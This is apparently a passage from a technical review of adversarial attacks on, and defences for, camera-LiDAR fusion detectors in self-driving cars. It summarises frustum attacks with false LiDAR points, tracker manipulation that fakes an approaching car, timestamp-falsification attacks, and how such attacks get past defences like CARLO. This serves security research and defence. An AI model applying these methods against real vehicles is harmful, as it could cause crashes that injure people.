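| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs combines candidate boxes from SECOND with those from an image detector, so comparing the two models comes close to isolating the effect of adding a camera. The camera clearly improved the guarantees. Fusion alone is not enough, however, since FocalsConv, also a fusion model, had no guaranteed detections when the distance changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends too much on image features.

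A zero in the table can mean that the detector fails or that the proof is too weak, and searching for the worst angle or distance helps to tell which. With the car turned by up to 30 degrees, the search found an angle that made FocalsConv's box inaccurate in every scenario, so the detector does fail. CLOCs's box stayed accurate in 98.4% of scenarios even at the worst angle found, although the proof covers only 53.2% of scenarios. SECOND's box stayed accurate in 54.8%, so its zero for overlap is partly due to a loose bound.

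The proof assumes that, within each tiny interval, the sensor data differ most at the interval's ends. Huang and colleagues checked this experimentally but did not prove it. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence for simulated scenes and images of only 64 by 87 pixels. They cover an ordinary car in an unusual position, but not a car with an adversarial patch on its rear.

Neither method covers the attack that matters most for a camera–LiDAR detector, a single object with adversarial colours and an adversarial shape. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate that might help. It covers a continuous change to one input and a discrete change to another at the same time, and the researchers tested it on filters for harmful combinations of text and images. An attack on LiDAR or depth data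 can also make both kinds of change, by shifting a measured distance slightly or deleting the measurement.

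## Detecting an attack from disagreement between sensors

A defence that detects an attack can be useful even if it doesn't recover the correct output. Two sensors should help with detection because they measure the same scene. If an altered camera image hides a car 30 metres ahead, the LiDAR still returns points from the car's rear, and software that compares the inputs can flag a solid object that the camera branch does not report.

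Where the disagreement between sensors appears depends on the attack. Changing every colour value by one level hardly alters the image, so a car's edges still line up with the LiDAR points and comparing the raw data does not reveal the attack. The changes grow as they pass through the image network, and the conflict appears only in the features or the final bounding boxes. False LiDAR points on an empty stretch of road already conflict with the image in the raw data.

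Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them, so every check needs a threshold. At ten frames a second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises a false alarm about every ten seconds.

### Visibility to a person

Whether a machine can detect an attack is a separate question from whether a person would notice it. Many papers limit visibility with a norm of the perturbation, as Zheng and colleagues do. Three other measures compare the altered picture with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is

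PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change in the colour values. A higher ratio means a fainter change. Changing every value by 2 levels gives 42 decibels, and changing every value by 8 gives 30. The measure ignores where the changes are. Changing every value by 10 levels gives 28 decibels, and so does changing 1% of the values by 100 levels, although the second change could be a conspicuous patch.

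The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results. For one window it is

SSIM = (2*m*₁*m*₂ + *C*₁)(2*v*₁₂ + *C*₂) / ((*m*₁² + *m*₂² + *C*₁)(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *C*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the windows' mean brightnesses, *v*₁ and *v*₂ their variances, *v*₁₂ their covariance, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) instead passes both pictures through a trained image network and measures the weighted distance between their features. The weights are fitted to people's judgements of similarity, and a score of zero means no difference.

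These measures are of little use for depth data, since passengers don't look at point clouds and most LiDAR light is infrared. They also don't predict whether a machine will detect the attack. An invisible one-level change to a picture can produce image features that the LiDAR data contradict, while an adversarial traffic cone is clearly visible but has colours that match its measured shape.

### Checks on geometry and final boxes

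The simplest checks use the point cloud alone. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) lists filters that remove isolated points, unusual clusters and points beyond the sensor's range. It adds that attackers can get past these filters by arranging false points to resemble a real object or by keeping them consistent over time.

Other checks rely on cars being opaque. CARLO, a defence against false LiDAR points, counts the laser rays that seem to pass through a detected object and rejects the object if there are too many. Shadow-Catcher examines the region behind the object, where a real object would block the laser.

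Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* that CARLO has weaknesses even against crude attacks. Fewer laser rays reach a distant car, so CARLO has less evidence for detecting a fake one. At 30 metres, it hardly reduced the success of attacks that add false points. CARLO also gave attackers a new way to hide a real car, by placing false points behind it. Rays then seem to have passed through the car, so CARLO rejects it. With 200 points, this worked over 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away.

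A camera provides evidence independent of the LiDAR. A defence called LIFE compares the objects that the two sensors detect, checks distinctive points in the camera images against the LiDAR's distances, and uses a learned model to predict what a sensor should have recorded. The matching rule in late fusion is a simpler check of the same kind, but it discards distance when it projects the LiDAR box into the image.

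### The odd-one-out network

A check can also compare the branches' features before each branch reduces its data to a few boxes. Yang, Lin and colleagues built such a check into their KITTI detector, which uses a picture, LiDAR depth and stereo depth. Three image networks of the same design turn these inputs into grids of features. The researchers trained the networks on clean data and then froze them.

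They added two parts after the image networks. The odd-one-out network receives all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each input being the altered one, and one for all three being clean. The fusion layer contains four small networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything. The layer combines their outputs as

*z* = *o*₁*e*₁ + *o*₂*e*₂ + *o*₃*e*₃ + *o*₄*e*₄

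where *o*₁ to *o*₄ are the probabilities and *e*₁ to *e*₄ the outputs of the small networks. If the picture has a 90% probability of being altered, 90% of the weight goes to the network that never receives the picture's features. The other 10% goes to networks that do use the picture, so an attack on it keeps a little influence.

During training, Yang and colleagues attacked each input in turn, computing each attack through the whole defended model. They trained the new parts to identify the altered input and still detect the objects. This training changed only about 3.3% of the model's parameters.

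The tests used ten-step PGD with a limit of 16/256 on each input. That limit is large for depth, since it would equal 5 metres if the depth map's scale covered 80 metres. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

| Fusion method | Clean | Picture attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, no defence | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
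| Average of three detectors, no defence | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| Latent ensemble layer, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
| Gating, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model built without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Averaging did not correct for the altered input because a branch's raw scores have no fixed upper limit, so a strong attack on one branch can outweigh the two clean ones. The odd-one-out network came within 6 points of what a perfect version could achieve, which is shown in the last row.

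The network correctly recognized clean data 96.2% of the time. Under attacks on the picture, LiDAR depth and stereo depth, it identified the altered input 93.5%, 98.2% and 98.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Yang and colleagues replaced its answers with random ones, average precision under the three attacks fell to 17.9, 1.8 and 1.1. The extra layers therefore provide almost no protection unless the network correctly identifies the altered input.

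Another method compares the boxes and confidence values from three separate detectors. Its verdicts were correct 86.8% to 94.4% of the time, and average precision under attack was 77.6 to 83.1. Comparing features probably works better because features retain context that the final boxes leave out.

The method depends on the inputs containing much of the same information. On KITTI, a detector using any one of the three inputs alone scored between 87.0 and 92.9 on clean data. Yang and colleagues also tested recognizing kitchen activities from pictures, motion and sound, which overlap less, and the network was correct on only 66.8% of clean recordings. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because sensors with less overlap add more information to each other but are harder to check against each other.

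The three KITTI inputs are also less independent than the test assumes. Yang and colleagues attacked the camera image and the stereo depth map separately, but a pattern painted on a real car could change both. If the two false inputs agreed, the network might discard the clean LiDAR data as the outlier. The paper leaves attacks on several inputs at once to future work.

Comparing features also requires branches that stay separate until late in the model. When Yang and colleagues attacked one of two frames in preliminary tests on video, a late-fusion model kept 46.9% accuracy and an early-fusion model kept 16.3%. In their YOLOv4 detectors, however, Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust to attacks on the whole picture, so neither design is safer in general.

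### Disagreement between only two sensors

When a system has only a camera and a LiDAR, a mismatch between them shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is wrong. If the camera branch detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR branch does not, an attacker may have either added a pedestrian to the image or removed one from the scan. With a third input, the system can use the majority result.

Deciding which sensor to trust takes further evidence. One input's features might look unnatural by themselves, or darkness might make the camera more likely to be wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using consistency over time when the current frame doesn't provide enough evidence. A pedestrian who suddenly appears in the camera image is more suspicious than one whom both sensors detected a moment ago.

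The vehicle can also respond without knowing which sensor is wrong. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) suggests slowing down and leaving more space when confidence is low. This is sensible if the attacker wants a collision, but an attacker who only wants the car to stop can succeed just by setting off the alarm.

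### Rejection by distance from class centres

Zheng and colleagues protected the colour-and-depth classifier RCFusion by checking its fused features rather than comparing the sensors. For each class, they averaged the 100 fused features over the class's training images to obtain a centre. The defence measures the Euclidean distance *E* from a new input's features to the centre of the predicted class, and rejects the input if *E* exceeds a threshold *β*.

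The threshold was raised in tiny steps until the defence rejected no more than 10% of clean training images. A robot with this defence would reject roughly one ordinary view in ten. A looser threshold would reject fewer ordinary views but could miss more attacks.

The scoring rule makes the defence look somewhat better than it is. Zheng and colleagues count a rejection as an error on clean images and as a correct answer on attacked ones. The 10% of images that the defence rejects when clean therefore count as correct under attack, even if the attack does nothing. They found that small patches raised the defended model's accuracy and attribute this to patched images landing far from all the normal data, but part of the rise may come from the scoring rule.

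For the adaptive attack, they replaced the hard threshold with a rejection score

*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (*E* − *β*)))

and multiplied every class score by 1 − *r*. The attack again minimises the margin between the correct class and the best wrong one. Suppose an altered mug scores 0.1 as a mug and 0.8 as a bowl. The margin is −0.7 if the defence accepts the image, but only −0.07 if *r* is 0.9. The loss therefore rewards the attack for moving the features back inside the threshold.

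The defended model's accuracy fell more slowly than the undefended model's but still reached zero with a large enough budget, so the attack works in principle. It may be weaker at small budgets, because the slope of *r* is only about three trillionths one unit beyond the threshold, which leaves the attack almost no gradient to follow back across it. Zheng and colleagues chose the factor of 30 after trying several values, but an attack that used a gentler curve in its early steps might succeed where theirs failed.

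By comparison, adversarial training improved RCFusion only slightly. The rejection rule did little for a plain ResNet-18, except on depth images from one of the two datasets. Fused features may be easier to protect with this rule, but the architecture also matters, since the rule worked better when RCFusion used AlexNet, an older image network.

### Adding the detector to the attack's objective

A more general adaptive attack gives the detector its own term and minimises

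*L*(task) + *λ* × *D*

The first term is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. *D* is the detector's score for how suspicious the input is, and *λ* sets the weight of *D*.

The earlier linear detector puts 80% of its weight on the camera and 20% on the depth data. Each branch gives the car a score of 1, which a full-budget attack on that branch lowers to −0.5. Suppose a check raises an alarm if the branches' scores differ by more than 1. If the attacker uses a share *a* of the camera budget, the fused score is 1 − 1.2*a* and the branches differ by 1.5*a*. Hiding the car takes more than 83% of the budget, which raises the alarm because any share above 67% does.

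With the squared difference as *D*, the attack settles at the following points:

| *λ* | Camera budget used | Fused score | Difference between branches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | −0.20 | 1.50 | Car hidden, alarm |
| 0.3 | 89% | −0.07 | 1.33 | Car hidden, alarm |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.36 | 0.80 | Car detected, no alarm |

No value of *λ* hides the car without triggering an alarm, so the camera attack fails even though the attacker knows exactly how the check works. In a real system, the gap between the two limits may be narrower or missing, and lowering the alarm threshold to widen the gap would cause more false alarms.

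A joint attack removes this conflict. With 85% of the camera budget and 20% of the depth budget, the fused score is −0.08 and the branches differ by 0.975, so the model misses the car and the detector raises no alarm. The detector term helps the attacker because it pushes the depth data in the same direction as the camera image.

Tests that ignore the defence can make a model look much more robust than it is. On the kitchen recordings, Yang and colleagues first attacked the images using a separate image-only classifier, then computed the attack through the whole defended model. Accuracy was 22.7% under the first attack and 6.2% under the second for the gating method, and 24.5% and 16.8% for odd-one-out fusion.

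The adaptive attack maximises the model's ordinary loss. Its gradient passes through the odd-one-out network, since that network's output controls the fusion, but the attack has no separate loss term for making the network output "all clean". Adding one would test the defence harder.

### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attack that makes the camera and LiDAR both report an object that isn't there. The attack inserts an image patch, which stands in for an infrared projection that fools the camera, and a cluster of LiDAR points at the same 3D position. A rule that accepts objects only when both sensors report them would accept the false one. The simulation shows a weakness in the fusion logic, but Khan did not build the light sources, so it does not establish that anyone could align the two signals on a road.

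A solid object leaves even less disagreement to detect, because every measurement of it is genuine. When Cao and colleagues' cone evaded both the camera and the LiDAR network, both networks' final boxes showed a clear road, and the colours and distances were consistent because they came from the same surface. The best remaining clue may be a cluster of LiDAR points on the road that belongs to no detected object.

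Hallyburton and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows nothing about the model can keep the camera and LiDAR in agreement while changing only the LiDAR data. A car's box in the camera image is compatible with an object at any distance within the box's frustum, the region of space that the box covers. Their frustum attack puts false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of or behind a real car. The attacker needs only a rough idea of where the car is. A random cloud of points about a metre wide worked about as well as points that copied the outline of a car.

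In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. Adding 20 false points 7 metres behind it made Frustum PointNets place its box there instead. The camera still detected the car, and the new box still projected onto the car in the image.

False points placed without regard to the camera image fooled AVOD and two cascaded models less than 5% of the time, so the camera helps against such attacks. Frustum attacks were far more successful. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million of them on KITTI data against three LiDAR-only and four fusion detectors. For cars between 15 and 60 metres away, the attacks could nearly always create a false car, although one fusion model was less vulnerable beyond 40 metres. The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points, up to 200, worked, so the result overstates the chance that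 a single attempt would succeed.

The researchers then added defences and measured how many of the successful attacks still worked. Under CARLO, at least 92% still worked against every detector. Under SVF, which gives each LiDAR point a confidence value based on the front view, 90% still worked against the one detector tested. Shadow-Catcher stopped more attacks, leaving 58% to 91% on the fusion models, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. The researchers rebuilt the defences because no source code was available, so the original versions might perform differently. They did not run LIFE, but argue that it would fail because it compares the sensors mostly in the image.

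An object's height in the image gives a hint about its distance, which none of the three tested defences uses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall is 50 pixels tall in the image at 30 metres. If false points move its box to 45 metres, the same 50 pixels imply a car 2.25 metres tall. Comparing the implied height with the normal range for cars could catch large shifts, but after a shift of a few metres the implied height would still fall within that range.

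Hallyburton and colleagues showed that the attack is partly practical by using a laser behind a parked car to place clusters of points at chosen distances in a real LiDAR's scan. They did not aim the laser at a moving vehicle.

### Consistency over time

A driving system normally tracks each object from frame to frame, which filters out many brief errors. The tracker predicts where the object should be next and accepts a new detection only if it is close enough to that prediction. If the predicted distance is 30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a common rule that accepts 99% of normal errors would accept any detection within 1.3 metres of the prediction. This rule rejects a false detection 7 metres from the prediction, but it can accept one that moves a metre per frame, and each accepted detection shifts the next prediction.

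Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this in simulation with about 60 false points per frame. In one scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later. In another, five false detections over one second made a car ahead appear to speed away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to drive too close to it.

Tracking can therefore strengthen an attack as well as block it. In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that creating a false object within 5 metres is difficult against modern LiDARs. Creating one further away that seems to be approaching is more feasible, because the vehicle's prediction software will then predict an imminent collision.

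Other checks compare an object's motion with its label. PercepGuard, which Shahriar and colleagues describe, flags, for example, an object labeled "person" that moves like a car. It would not catch a false car that moves like a real one.

### Timing errors

All comparisons between sensors assume that the data come from the same moment. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 pictures a second and LiDARs complete 10 to 20 scans, so software pairs each picture with the scan whose timestamp is closest. If the two are a tenth of a second apart, a car crossing the road at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres between them. At a distance of 30 metres, that movement shifts the car 50 pixels in the picture, and a strict check would raise a false alarm.

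An attacker can also cause such mismatches deliberately. DejaVu, an attack by Shahriar and colleagues, leaves the measurements intact but falsifies their timestamps, so the software pairs a current camera image with an old depth scan. The attack requires access to the vehicle's internal network but no gradients.

| Delay | MVX-Net on KITTI, AP for cars | BEVFusion on nuScenes, AP for cars |
|---|---|---|
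| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Picture, one frame | Almost unchanged | 7.4% lower |
| LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | Similar to LiDAR alone | 9.6 |

Much of the loss probably comes from boxes in outdated positions, since a small shift is enough to fail the overlap test. The last row is the most troubling for detection because if both streams are equally late, the picture and scan still match, and comparing them doesn't reveal the delay. In a simulator, old LiDAR data made the driving software Autoware hit an oncoming truck in one run and brake for a vehicle that had already passed in another. Shahriar and colleagues did not test a real vehicle.

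They also built one of the few recent detectors with measured results. It converts camera and LiDAR features into a common form and compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans, giving nine similarity scores. In synchronised data, the matching pairs should be the most similar. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the boundary of normal data, then flags unusual patterns in the scores.

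Shahriar and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked sample a higher alarm score than a clean one. The AUC was 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes for constant timing errors, and 0.918 and 0.881 for random errors, which resemble ordinary timing jitter. They trained the detector on the first half of the clean test data and used the second half in the evaluation, so it might do worse in unfamiliar places. They did not attack the detector itself.

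Other recent work mostly proposes such checks. Khan and colleagues list defences based on consistency between sensors as missing from research on road vehicles. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, outlines a system that estimates each sensor's reliability, compares the sensors and switches between them. The paper presents its formulas as illustrations and leaves the loss of accuracy and the added delay to future research.

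Protecting the clock may be more effective against timing attacks than comparing camera and depth data. Shahriar and colleagues recommend cryptographically signed timestamps from secure hardware, message counters and several independent time sources. These could also expose an equal delay in both streams, which comparing the data could not reveal.
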